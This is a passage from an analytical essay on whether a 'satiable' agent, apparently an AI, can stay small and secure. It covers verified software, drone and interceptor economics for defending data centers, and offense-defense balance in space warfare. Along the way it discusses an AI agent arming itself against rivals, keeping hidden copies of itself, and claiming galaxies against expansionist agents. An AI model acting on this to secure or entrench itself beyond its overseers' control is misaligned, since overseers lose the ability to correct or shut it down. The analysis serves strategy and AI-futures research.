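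A satiable agent could also choose programs that are slower but easier to verify. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an AI replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one. In those cases it proved all 250 requirements, compared with 201 when it had to keep the original algorithm. The lost speed might matter to an agent racing its rivals for growth, but a satiable agent needs only enough speed to meet its goals.

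Large agents still have one advantage, because they can use each proof on more machines. Suppose the small agent owns 100 units of resources and needs 10 for a proof of its software. The neighbor owns a million units and runs a thousand times as much code, so its proofs take 10,000. The small agent uses 10 percent of its resources on proofs and the neighbor only 1 percent. Published proofs would narrow this gap. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have released theirs, so another user of the same system would need almost no resources for the proof.

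A proof is also safer to accept from a stranger than a security test is. An agent that lets its neighbor look for flaws has to trust the neighbor to report them all. If the neighbor supplies a proof instead, the agent can check it without trusting anyone, as long as its checker is sound and it understands what the theorem means. Checking a proof also takes far less work than writing one. The AI agents spent over 2,000 hours on the xv6 proof, and a 24-core machine can check all of it in about 81 minutes. For the theorem about what appears on the screen, a reader would have to understand some 4,600 lines of definitions and a standard model of the processor, but none of the 1.6 million lines of proof.

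Cheap proofs therefore help a small agent most against attacks on its code, and leave it exposed if the neighbor can get in another way. Martin Dehnel-Wild of the software company Kry10 argued at the seL4 summit that security aims to make attacks so costly that adversaries focus elsewhere. But a neighbor that wants this particular data center would look for another way into it. Suppose breaking in through the software costs the neighbor 50 units, tampering with a shipment of chips costs 80, and storming the building costs 300. Perfect software raises the least the neighbor must spend to get in from 50 to only 80. If the agent can then secure its supply of chips, that minimum rises to 300, and only stronger physical defenses can raise it further.

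## Drones, interceptors and hardened infrastructure

Wrecking the data center could take the neighbor far fewer than the 300 units it would need to storm the building. The agent depends on chips, power and cooling equipment at a fixed location, and proofs about its software can't protect that hardware from a bomb.

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider (a company that rents out computing on the largest scale), according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that the fire-suppression systems added water damage. In September, AWS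 concluded that it could not restore customer data stored only at two of the sites. By then, most customers had recovered using backups or copies in other regions.

A month after the AWS strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports. In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's counterpart to Google, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Yandex's supercomputers there ran on American chips that Russia will struggle to replace. Data centers are hard to defend because they are large and immobile, and hard to replace because they take so much money and labor to build.

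### The price of a drone and the price of stopping it

The cost-exchange ratio compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. When Houthi forces in Yemen attacked ships in the Red Sea, news reports often noted that the US Navy was firing $2 million missiles at $2,000 drones, a ratio of 1,000 to 1 in the attacker's favor. JAPCC's *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence* puts the ratio in these engagements between 2 to 1 and 100 to 1, because the Houthis also used more expensive weapons. In the war with Iran, the United States fired Patriot missiles costing nearly $4 million each at drones that typically cost less than $100,000, according to Hvylya's *$4 Million vs. $100,000*.

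These ratios leave out the value of what the missile protects. Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* argues that an interceptor's cost should be compared with the loss it prevents. If a drone would do $10 million of damage to a data center, the owner saves $6 million by shooting the drone down with a $4 million missile.

But the owner also has to be able to keep firing. If a rival sent 1,000 drones at $35,000 each, the raid would cost $35 million, and the owner would need $4 billion of missiles to stop it even if none missed. A defender can compare a missile's price with the damage it would prevent to decide whether a shot is worthwhile, and with the drone's price to help judge how many raids it can survive. Attackers may deliberately exploit the gap between the two prices. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests that striking data centers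 fits Iran's aim of running down its enemies' stocks of air-defense missiles.

An inexpensive way to stop a missile can also be risky. *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the destroyer USS Gravely used its close-range gun against an anti-ship missile. The bullets probably cost less than the missile, but using the gun meant letting the missile come within a mile of a ship worth about $2 billion.

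Misses raise costs for the attacker as well. Russia's main long-range attack drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design, and most never reach their targets. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* estimates that Russia spends roughly $350,000 on Shaheds for each target it hits. That would be the cost per hit if each drone cost $35,000 and nine in ten failed. Russia's most cost-effective missile seems to cost about $1 million per target hit.

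### A raid of 100 drones

Ukraine has changed the cost ratio with interceptor drones, small aircraft that chase and destroy other drones. DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* puts the price of one model, the Sting, at $2,000 to $2,500, compared with $20,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's interceptor drones now account for 30% of air defense kills* prices interceptors at $3,000 to $5,000 and reports that President Zelensky put their average success rate at 68 percent.

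Suppose an interceptor costs $4,000, a Shahed costs $35,000, and a rival sends 100 Shaheds at the data center. If every interceptor hit its target, the agent could stop the $3.5 million raid with 100 interceptors, which would cost $400,000. But at a success rate of 68 percent, 32 of the Shaheds would get through. If the raid arrives too quickly for second attempts, the agent has to launch several interceptors at each Shahed from the start. With four per Shahed, about one Shahed in 100 gets through, assuming the interceptors succeed or fail independently.

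The agent also needs radar and crews. No published figure fits a single site, so the table assumes $10 million a year.

| What the agent counts | Its cost for each raid | Attack spending offset by each dollar |
|---|---|---|
| One interceptor per Shahed, with no misses | $0.4 million | $8.75 |
| Four interceptors per Shahed | $1.6 million | $2.19 |
| The same, plus sensors and crews, with ten raids a year | $2.6 million | $1.35 |
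| The same, with one raid a year | $11.6 million | $0.30 |

A ratio of almost nine to one in the defender's favor can therefore become more than three to one against it, even though neither weapon's price has changed. Sensors and crews cost the same however often the rival attacks, so their cost per raid is highest for an agent that faces few raids.

How many interceptors the agent should buy depends on the damage they would prevent. If each Shahed that gets through does $10 million of damage, a seventh interceptor per Shahed is worth its price, because it adds $400,000 to the cost of defending against the raid and prevents about $730,000 of expected damage. An eighth is not worth buying, because it would prevent only about $230,000.

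As in Garfinkel and Dafoe's missile example, the defender's costs rise faster than the attacker's as the attack grows. Against 10,000 Shaheds, the agent would need eight interceptors per drone to keep the number that get through to about one. The raid would cost the rival 100 times as much as before, but the interceptors would cost the agent 200 times as much. Each dollar the agent spent on interceptors would then offset only $1.09 of the rival's spending on the attack.

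### How the ratio moved over Ukraine

CSIS's *Drone Saturation* reports that Russia's drone launches rose from about 200 a week in September 2024 to more than 1,000, and that Russia often lost over 75 percent of its drones. Ukraine could not afford enough missiles for raids of this size, so it relied increasingly on jamming, which makes drones less accurate without shooting them down. By mid-2025, the raids were overwhelming Ukraine's missile defenses faster than its allies could resupply them, according to Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026).

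Zelensky set a production target for interceptor drones in July 2025, and by January 7, 2026, Ukraine was making 1,500 a day, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine started 2026 with record anti-Shahed drone production*. By the end of winter, they accounted for about 30 percent of the Russian drones that Ukraine destroyed, according to the responsible air force commander, quoted in Romanenko's *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (2026). Just Security reports that they made 70 percent of Shahed kills around Kyiv in February, and also describes mobile gun crews and automated anti-aircraft guns. One interceptor model, the P1-Sun, had shot down more than 3,000 Shaheds by late April, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026), which adds that factories could make two or three times as many interceptors as Ukraine needed.

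Russia responded with faster drones. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) reports that Ukraine's interceptors relied on a network of sensors, some of which located Shaheds by the sound of their piston engines. The first jet-powered version flew at 300 to 350 kilometers per hour, about twice as fast as the old one. Faster drones can cut a gun crew's time to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*. Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of drones that Ukraine stopped began to fall, according to Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*.

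The jet drones cost Russia several times as much as the old ones, so Ukraine's interceptors had at least forced Russia to pay more. But the jet drones also forced Ukraine to use more expensive defenses. In *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, Fenbert (2026) reports that the interception rate for jet drones rose from about 55 percent in September to at least 80 percent in early December, and that Ukraine stops 95 to 100 percent of propeller-driven Shaheds. However, F-16 fighters make 40 percent of the jet drone kills, and Ukraine is short of missiles for the F-16s.

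Ukraine's better interception rate only modestly reduced the number of Russian jet drones that got through, because Russia had increased its launches by more than half. In September, roughly 300 a week got past Ukraine's defenses. In one week in late November, Ukraine shot down 77 percent, but 255 still got through, according to Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. Zelensky says Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

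Most of these numbers come from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in making their defenses look good. Meduza notes that photographs of wreckage and videos of interceptions support the general picture but can't confirm exact percentages.

Each side took months or years to adapt. Ukraine went from setting a target to mass-producing interceptors in about six months. Russia took about two and a half years to go from experimental jet drones to 3,000 a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*. Ukraine reached an 80 percent interception rate roughly half a year after the first large jet raids. A country can lose some power plants in that half year and keep fighting, but an agent with one data center might not survive the first month, so it would need spare defenses before it knew what the next weapon was.

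Even very successful defenses against drones may do nothing against other weapons. Ukraine stopped only 8 percent of Russia's ballistic missiles between September and November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). Ballistic missiles can be stopped, and only a handful of the 200 that Iran fired at Israel in one night in October 2024 got through. But Modern War Institute sees no low-cost substitute for the systems that stopped the rest.

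### Whether drones favor attackers

Before most of this happened, Calcara et al. (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, challenged the common view that drones favor attackers and help weak states catch up with strong ones. They argue that drones are vulnerable to air and ground defenses and need costly equipment and trained operators. They also describe air warfare as a contest between hiders and finders, in which an army can defeat drones by concealing its forces on the ground. In a companion article, *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues object that most writers had assumed, without testing it, that new technologies make attack easier.

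Later writers put more weight on numbers. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) argues that inexpensive drones have changed war through a "mass effect", drawing on Lanchester's laws, a set of formulas for losses in battle. Under the best known, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. A neighbor with ten times as many drones would then match an agent whose drones were each 100 times as effective. The formula assumes that every drone can attack every opponent, which is less likely when the defender only has to cover the approaches to one building.

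Small drones now cause up to 70 percent of casualties on some parts of the Ukrainian front, according to *America's Drone Delusion* (2025). However, the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the argument that drones cannot take or hold ground, and Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, questions how long drones will dominate, given the rapid progress of countermeasures. Drone swarms might also follow Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, in which larger investments on both sides help attackers at first and defenders later.

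The skeptics' best arguments are somewhat weaker when applied to the data-center agent. A drone that can't hold ground can still destroy chips. Calcara et al. consider hiding an important defense, but a large building that gives off heat all day is much harder to hide than a tank. Their argument about the cost of drone warfare is also weaker now for the simplest drones, since some interceptors cost $3,000 and guide themselves to the target in the last stage of flight. The argument holds up better for the wider system, because those interceptors still need the sensor network.

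Ukraine has held off a much larger country, partly by making six to nine times as many drones as Russia per working-age person. But Just Security estimates that Ukraine spends 40 percent of its GDP on its military, compared with 7.5 percent for Russia. A satiable agent that had to spend 40 percent of its resources on defense would need about 167 units to have 100 left for its goals, or two-thirds more than if it needed no defense. An agent without allies might need even more, since Ukraine also receives weapons from its allies.

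### Burying, dispersing and moving computation

Besides using interceptors, the owner of a fixed site can protect it by limiting the damage each hit does. The UAE is revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, one of the largest outside the United States, because of the Iran war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The original plan was for a single site of ten square miles. The UAE now intends to build a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026).

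*中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, lists measures that officials are considering, including underground construction, blast-resistant concrete, jammers, drone and missile interceptors, and spare power and cooling. The most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside a mountain. The list has no prices, but the first phase of the campus costs $30 billion, so spending even 1 percent more on protection would add $300 million. For the same amount, a rival could buy more than 8,500 Shaheds at $35,000 each.

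Burial may still be a good investment because it doesn't get used up. A roof that can withstand one Shahed's warhead can withstand the next, at least after repairs, so the rival has to buy a bigger weapon instead of more of the same. Larger sites benefit more because a bunker's volume grows faster than the surface that needs armor. A bunker of the same shape with 1,000 times the volume has only 100 times the surface, so it needs a tenth as much armor per chip.

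Few companies have hardened their data centers against attack from the air. According to Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, most above-ground sites rely on measures such as fences, vehicle barriers and blast-proof windows, which are meant to protect against car bombs and intruders. Cawley (2026), in *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed*, reports that Russia is considering camouflage and underground sites for its data centers. But a buried data center still needs some cooling equipment near the surface to get rid of its heat.

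Power is another weak point. The AWS strikes damaged buildings and disrupted electricity, and Russia has spent the winter attacking Ukraine's energy facilities. An agent that generates its own electricity doesn't depend on a distant plant and a long power line, but it has to protect the generator and store fuel for it. If it uses solar panels instead, they can't go underground.

Dispersal reduces how much spare capacity the agent needs. Suppose an attack has a 10 percent chance of destroying any given site. An agent with one large data center needs a second one of the same size to be 99 percent sure that enough capacity will survive. If it divides the same capacity among ten small sites, it needs only a few extra sites.

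| Small sites owned, when ten are enough | Chance that at least ten survive |
|---|---|
| 10 | 35% |
| 11 | 70% |
| 12 | 89% |
| 13 | 97% |
| 14 | 99% |

Fourteen small sites give an agent about the same security as two large ones, with 40 percent spare capacity instead of 100 percent. This calculation assumes that each site survives or fails independently, but a new weapon that defeats one site's defenses will probably defeat the others' too. Each small site also needs its own guards, unless it is close enough to another site to share them.

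Unlike a power plant, an agent can also move its software elsewhere and leave the chips behind. Most AWS customers recovered that way. Ukraine moved much of its government computing to foreign clouds in 2022, which put it out of reach of Russian missiles but left the country dependent on vulnerable network connections, according to Atlantic Council (2026). Lowy Institute's *When war reaches the cloud, AI becomes a target* notes that 17 submarine cables through the Red Sea carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa.

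The same article says that the largest cloud companies can shift work between regions fairly quickly because they operate all over the world. The data-center agent can do so only if somebody rents it space. It would then have a copy of itself on someone else's machines, and their owner could read the copy, alter it or switch it off.

### The minimum size for protection

Some of these costs hardly depend on how much a site produces. Suppose one team with radar and interceptors can protect five square kilometers and costs $10 million a year, not counting the interceptors it fires. An average data center covers about 100,000 square feet, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which is less than a five-hundredth of that area. The owner of a data center that stands alone would still pay the full $10 million. A campus the size of the UAE's original plan would need six teams, which would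 cost $60 million a year, or $60,000 per building if it held 1,000 average data centers.

So protection has a minimum efficient size, below which the owner pays for coverage it can't use. That pushes a small agent to grow until its buildings fill the area that one team can protect. After that, a second area needs a second team and the cost per building stops falling, so a satiable agent could stop growing. Growth caused by a low λ is different because each addition itself needs more guarding.

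The agent needs interceptors, by contrast, in proportion to the size of the raid. If a campus of 1,000 buildings attracts 1,000 times as many drones as a single building, its size saves nothing on interceptors, and it may need more interceptors per drone. Modern War Institute expects giant campuses to become high-value targets. A small site also has less area to defend. CSIS explains that the navy needed long-range interceptors to protect shipping across a wide area, but cheaper short-range ones would have been enough to protect one ship.

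Instead of growing, small agents could use a team's full coverage by settling close together. If 500 agents with one building each settled in the same five square kilometers, they could share the team for $20,000 a year apiece. They would have to agree on who pays, because the team would protect every building in the area, including those whose owners contribute nothing.

Manufacturing has larger economies of scale, but a small agent can benefit from them as a customer. It can buy 400 interceptors at the price offered by a factory that makes 1,500 a day, without owning the factory. Ukraine's spare production capacity could supply such buyers in peacetime, but in a crisis the seller may need everything it makes. A defender that relies on outside suppliers can run short, as Ukraine has with missiles for its F-16s, even when it has the aircraft and the pilots.

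The agent could also ask a government to protect it. Russian companies tried this and got little help. After drones hit a refinery and a drone factory in Tatarstan in April 2024, the head of the republic told industrialists that "no one will protect us but ourselves", according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Businesses have since asked the Russian government to cover part of the cost of protection. Factories that pay taxes and supply an army at war are presumably more valuable to a government than a satiable agent that keeps to itself, so the agent should not count on better treatment.

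Renting space from a large cloud company would solve several of these problems, since the company already has many sites and can spread the cost of guarding them. But the agent would also be exposed to attacks aimed at the company. Cloud companies work for governments and armed forces, which RUSI considers one reason someone might attack them. In March, the banks and payment platforms that used AWS in the Gulf lost service along with its other customers there. An agent that no one has reason to attack might be safer in its own building, with a copy of itself stored elsewhere.

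## Conflict between settled star systems and galaxies

Many people who think satiable agents can stay small expect defense to be strongest in space, because an agent there could keep moving, while a data center on Earth stays where its enemies last saw it. The agent's enemies might also be light-years away.

The offense–defense balance between star systems and galaxies matters more in the long run, because nearly all resources are off the Earth and nobody owns them yet. If whoever settles a region first can defend it with few resources, satiable agents could keep what they claimed and expansionists could keep the rest for billions of years, even without trusting each other. If attackers have the advantage, an agent that stops growing early may eventually lose everything to one that keeps growing.

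In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Beren Millidge (2025), an AI researcher who notes that he is not a physicist, argues in detail that defenders have the advantage. He imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. He assumes that each side controls its whole galaxy, has developed every useful technology and is about as strong as the other, and that nothing travels faster than light.

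### Lasers

The attacker could surround each of its stars with a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures the star's light, and use the energy to power lasers aimed at a single target. Millidge puts their combined power at about 10³⁵ watts. Blowing the Earth apart takes roughly 10³² joules, which the lasers would deliver in about a millisecond. (Millidge writes 10 microseconds, but his own figures imply a millisecond.) The defender would get no warning, because no signal can travel faster than the laser light.

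An attacker in Andromeda would have trouble aiming the beam at a target that can move. Light from the target takes 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and the beam takes just as long to come back, so the attacker's information is five million years old when the beam arrives. Stars and planets follow predictable orbits over that time, so anything built around them is still an easy target, but a habitat with engines can change course.

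A rough calculation shows how much energy a small change of course would force an attacker to use. Suppose a habitat weighing a billion tons changes its velocity by 100 meters per second in a random direction, just after the light the attacker will use to aim has left it. Ignoring the gravity of nearby stars, five million years later the habitat could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 1.7 light-years, as seen from Andromeda. If the attacker's beam covered all of it at once, the light would be about a tenth as bright as sunlight on Earth and do no harm, so the attacker would have to sweep a narrower beam across the circle. If destroying the habitat takes a billion joules per square meter, enough to melt about ten centimeters of steel, the sweep takes about 8 × 10⁴¹ joules, or three months of the weapon's entire output. The change of course takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ joules, or 100 times that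 with a very wasteful engine, so the attacker uses at least 10²⁴ times as much energy as the habitat.

Millidge's cautious defender would have billions of such habitats. It would extract hydrogen from its stars to fuel the habitats, and each habitat would change its orbit at random every few thousand years. Attacking such a civilization would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". But widely scattered computers take a long time to exchange signals, so the fastest and most powerful minds need dense clusters of hardware that a laser could hit. This limitation, like the slower speed of verified programs, would matter less to a satiable agent.

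*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics review of Millidge's essay, accepts his conclusion but disputes several of the steps. One objection is that he underestimates how much laser beams spread out. Millidge thinks a laser array thousands of kilometers across could focus on a spot a few hundred kilometers wide in another galaxy, while the review says the array would have to be 100 to 1,000 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the sun. Neither figure fits the standard formula, which the review itself uses. For visible light and a spot 300 kilometers in radius, the formula gives an array width of about 50 million kilometers, a third of the distance from the Earth to the sun. That is about 10,000 times Millidge's figure, but an array that size would still fit around a single star, so the laser remains a threat to any target that doesn't move.

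The review also objects that lasers spread across a galaxy could not coordinate during a battle, because signals between them would take thousands of years. But an attacker could set a firing schedule long in advance.

### Projectiles

The attacker could also launch solid objects at close to the speed of light. At 90 percent of that speed, each kilogram carries as much energy as a 28-megaton bomb, so the projectile needs no explosives. Unlike a laser beam, it can carry sensors and small engines, which let it select a target late in its flight and follow a habitat that changes course.

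Because the projectile is slower than light, the defender has time to respond. Light from the launch reaches the Milky Way about 280,000 years before the projectile does. Millidge expects decades or centuries of warning even if the defender notices the projectile only when it is near the galaxy's edge. The defender can deflect the projectile instead of destroying it, because space is so empty that a projectile slightly off course will almost certainly hit nothing. A laser can boil material off one side, which pushes the projectile the other way, and can blind its sensors so that it can't steer back.

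According to the review, this push would probably take a lot of energy. It estimates that a defender who started pushing about an hour before impact would need about 10²⁰ joules of laser energy to make a million-ton projectile miss a target 100 kilometers across. But accelerating that projectile to 90 percent of the speed of light takes about 10²⁶ joules, so even by the review's estimate, the attacker uses a million times as much energy as the defender.

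This comparison leaves out the resources needed to detect the projectile in time. Attackers could keep their projectiles cold and dark, add decoys, and send the waves to arrive at the same time as lasers that destroy the defender's telescopes. Each projectile could also split into many smaller ones near its target. In Millidge's scenario, the defender therefore needs sensors far outside its galaxy and hidden spares to replace those it loses. He thinks a large object moving that fast through nearly empty space will probably be noticeable.

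### Invasion fleets

Lasers and projectiles can wreck a galaxy, but occupying it takes an invasion fleet, which has to slow down when it arrives. Because the fleet can't count on anyone there to help it brake, it has to carry braking fuel, which the attacker must accelerate along with the ships. If the engines expel their exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, which is generous for nuclear fusion, stopping from 90 percent of the speed of light takes about 2.5 million tons of ships and fuel for every ton that arrives. Stopping from half the speed of light takes only about 240 tons, but the defender could then see the launch 2.5 million years before the fleet arrived.

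Braking also reveals the fleet, because the exhaust points toward the defender and the engines burn for thousands of years. The review points out that ships could brake without fuel with magnetic sails, which drag against the thin gas in space. This would solve much of the fuel problem, but the sails would give off radiation that the defender could see.

A fleet that survives all this arrives without industry, millions of light-years from home. Millidge therefore expects an attacker to bombard the galaxy first, perhaps for millions of years, and then send small self-replicating probes to settle in the wreckage. Any surviving probes could build lasers inside the defender's galaxy and aim them using information only hundreds or thousands of years old.

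He thinks a prepared defender could withstand such a campaign with a fairly small share of its resources, while the attacker would spend more than it could gain. But an attacker that hates the defender might fight at a loss, and a young civilization that still lives around its stars might not survive a first strike.

His essay also leaves out cyberattacks, which he expects to favor defenders because cryptography has favored them so far. The weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 make this less certain. Distance also does little to protect defenders from a message that takes over their lasers.

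### Who gets to keep a galaxy

In a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin restates Millidge's argument and concludes that the universe would probably become a stable patchwork in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first. Even a paperclip maker would get more paperclips by using its own galaxy than by invading the next one. An attacker with a concrete grievance could probably get what it wanted with fewer resources by negotiating. The land grab would last only a few million years, but the ownership it decides could be permanent.

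A satiable agent in such a universe need not keep growing, but it must claim what it needs before others take everything. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research warns that a race to launch space probes could disadvantage agents that want to reflect first.

The patchwork is also a partial answer to the worry that an agent guarding something forever must prepare for aliens of unknown strength. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry all but the nearest galaxies out of reach, so most possible attackers also have a limited time to reach the agent. After that, only rivals in its own small group of galaxies could threaten it.

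In a comment on Carlsmith's talk about locusts, Greenblatt informally guesses that there is perhaps an 80 percent chance that space combat favors defense in most respects, so leaving locusts unchecked would lose only about 20 percent of the future's expected value. He reasons that things in space are far away and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first can protect them with a small fraction of the resources there. Millidge's reasoning is much the same, so their agreement adds little evidence.

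Greenblatt also raises two problems for his own view. One is that the most efficient large structures may be easy to hit, because they can't change course fast enough. Suppose scattered habitats get half as much out of each ton of hydrogen as a Dyson sphere. A satiable agent would then need twice as much hydrogen to meet the same goals, so safety would take as much hydrogen as everything else it wants. Its rivals would face the same choice, but could give up half their output and still have plenty.

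An attacker might also set off a destructive chain reaction, for example by making stars explode. The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space changes to a more stable state and a bubble of destruction spreads at nearly the speed of light. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 40 percent chance that agents in our universe could cause it. If they can, even an agent with few resources might be able to destroy everything, unless somebody policed every region to prevent it.

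No value of λ would help against such an attack. The threat of vacuum decay might let a very small agent deter a very large one, but it would also give every neighbor a reason to disarm or eliminate small agents before they learned how to trigger it.

### Destroying and capturing

Another commenter thought it contradictory to expect both vacuum decay and a defensive advantage. Greenblatt replied that he used "defense dominance" to mean that whoever reaches resources first can easily defend them from others who want them. Vacuum decay gives nobody any resources, so he treats it separately.

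As with drones and the data center, the balance can favor the attacker when the aim is destruction and the defender when the aim is capture. A rival that only wants to destroy can use lasers and projectiles. One that wants a galaxy's hydrogen also has to send ships or probes, get them past the surviving defenses and hold what they take. A satiable agent needs the balance to favor defense against both kinds of attack.

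The best-known fears about space warfare concern destruction. Gwern argues in *Colder Wars* that mutual deterrence would fail in space and that first strikes are almost certain. Early in the Cold War, some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had many nuclear weapons, because a nuclear attack could come from many places at once, with little warning, and do enormous damage that no defense could stop. Gwern thinks these reasons would apply even more strongly in space.

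Gwern agrees with Millidge that a planet with good telescopes and one huge laser would beat any plausible fleet, because spaceships are visible from far away, can't carry much armor and have trouble getting rid of the heat from enemy lasers. Gwern's attacker would instead push a comet or asteroid toward the planet from the outskirts of the victim's system. The Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, contains an estimated 70,000 bodies more than 100 kilometers across, and many more smaller ones that could still do terrible damage.

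A comet falling from there without further propulsion would take about 45 years to reach the Earth, so a watchful defender would have decades to push it aside. Gwern answers that the attacker could bury lasers in the comet, use its ice to cool them and shoot at anything that tried to deflect it. Even if the comet's defenses lost every exchange, the attack would succeed if they delayed the defenders until impact. He admits that it is unclear which side would win.

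The target's size and ability to move also matter. If the defender begins to push a projectile 4,000 seconds before impact, a sideways speed of 25 meters per second is enough to make it miss by 100 kilometers. A projectile aimed at the center of the Earth would need 1,600 meters per second to miss the planet. Gwern's argument therefore applies best to a civilization that lives on planets and much less well to Millidge's scattered habitats.

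Gwern also argues that it would be hard to tell who was behind a comet attack. Investigators can trace a nuclear bomb to the country that made it, but a comet from the victim's own system carries no evidence of who pushed it. An attacker could also steal a comet from a third party's system to frame that party. This makes it hard to deter attacks by threatening punishment, which is a problem for small agents that need others to punish their attackers. The problem matters less if an attack would use more resources than the attacker would gain.

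The security dilemma would remain even if defense took far fewer resources than attack. Millidge points out that the lasers a civilization uses to send power around its galaxy can also strike another galaxy, and similar lasers can push incoming projectiles aside. Neighbors therefore can't tell from the equipment what its owner intends. Jervis argues that when offensive and defensive arms look alike, the situation is less dangerous if defense has the advantage than if offense does.

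### From galaxies to a single site

Most of these defensive advantages come from distance, and they shrink as the rivals get closer. The table shows how far a habitat could move in the time light takes to make the round trip to an attacker, again assuming the habitat changes its velocity by 100 meters per second.

| Where the attacker is | Round trip for light | How far the habitat could move |
|---|---|---|
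| Andromeda | 5 million years | 1.7 light-years |
| The nearest star to the sun | 8.5 years | 27 million kilometers |
| As far away as Neptune | 8 hours | 3,000 kilometers |
| As far away as the moon | 2.6 seconds | 260 meters |

Against an attacker at the nearest star, the habitat has to change course at least every 8.5 years instead of every five million, and the attacker has a much smaller area to sweep. At the same billion joules per square meter, a laser with the full output of the sun could cover that area in under two hours and destroy a million such habitats in about two centuries. If the attacker were only as far away as the moon, moving 260 meters would leave most of a habitat several kilometers wide in the beam.

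The defender also gets less warning of a projectile. If the attacker launches it from the nearest star at 90 percent of the speed of light, the defender has less than six months. Millidge accepts that offense and defense are "much more finely balanced" between neighboring star systems, or between factions within one galaxy, but he still thinks the defender has a small advantage.

Within a single planetary system, conquest may remain difficult while other kinds of harm become easy. An article in Nautilus suggests that distance and energy requirements could prevent a full assault, but that the two sides could still bomb cargo ships, jam radio signals and cut off supplies. Space habitats are fragile, and one large hole could kill thousands of people. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell thinks this vulnerability might keep the peace through mutually assured destruction. A small agent could deter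 a neighbor this way only if it could threaten something the neighbor couldn't bear to lose, and a neighbor with thousands of habitats could withstand the loss of several.

Dispersal still helps at these distances. Inkstick argues that constellations of thousands of satellites, such as Starlink, are shifting the balance in Earth orbit toward defense. An attacker then has to destroy many satellites instead of a few. But an agent must either have enough resources to own many units or share a constellation with others.

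Distance gives the data center on Earth almost no protection. The building can't dodge, its attacker can see it with almost no delay, and a missile may arrive within minutes. However, the site can use the ground as armor and nearby water for cooling, two advantages that Gwern lists for planetary defenders.

### Small agents in someone else's galaxy

Moving the data center's work into space would not by itself make the agent as secure as Millidge's defender. The agent might have one habitat, while that defender owns a galaxy, including telescopes wider than the solar system and enough lasers to meet thousands of projectiles at once. If λ is a million, as in the energy comparison for projectiles, the formula for a minimum viable defense implies that the agent would still need about 100,000 stars to withstand a rival that could commit a galaxy of 100 billion. Without them, it would have to rely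 on its rivals attacking only for profit.

A single habitat is hardly worth attacking from Andromeda. Even if its billion tons were all hydrogen, fusing them would release about 6 × 10²⁶ joules, and the laser sweep in the earlier calculation used about 10¹⁵ times as much. A neighbor in the same galaxy could reach the habitat much more easily and might have a stronger reason to attack it. Millidge advises the owner of a galaxy to track any significant use of matter or energy inside it, and to destroy hostile self-replicating probes before they can grow. The owner might mistake a satiable agent's habitat for an enemy foothold, or might not bother to check. The patchwork of galaxies is therefore safest for satiable agents that are content with a whole galaxy. An agent with much less territory needs the galaxy's owner to tolerate it, or needs a remote place that nobody else has claimed.

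It also matters where the rivals come from. After Carlsmith's talk, a questioner asked whether a civilization that limited competition at home would lose to aliens that hadn't. He agreed that it might lose or get caught in an arms race if it met such aliens, but he guesses life is so rare that nobody else is within reach. If he is right, all the rivals will start out on or near the Earth. They will first have to live close together, where defenders have the least warning and the least room to dodge, and some may lose everything before they can move light-years apart.
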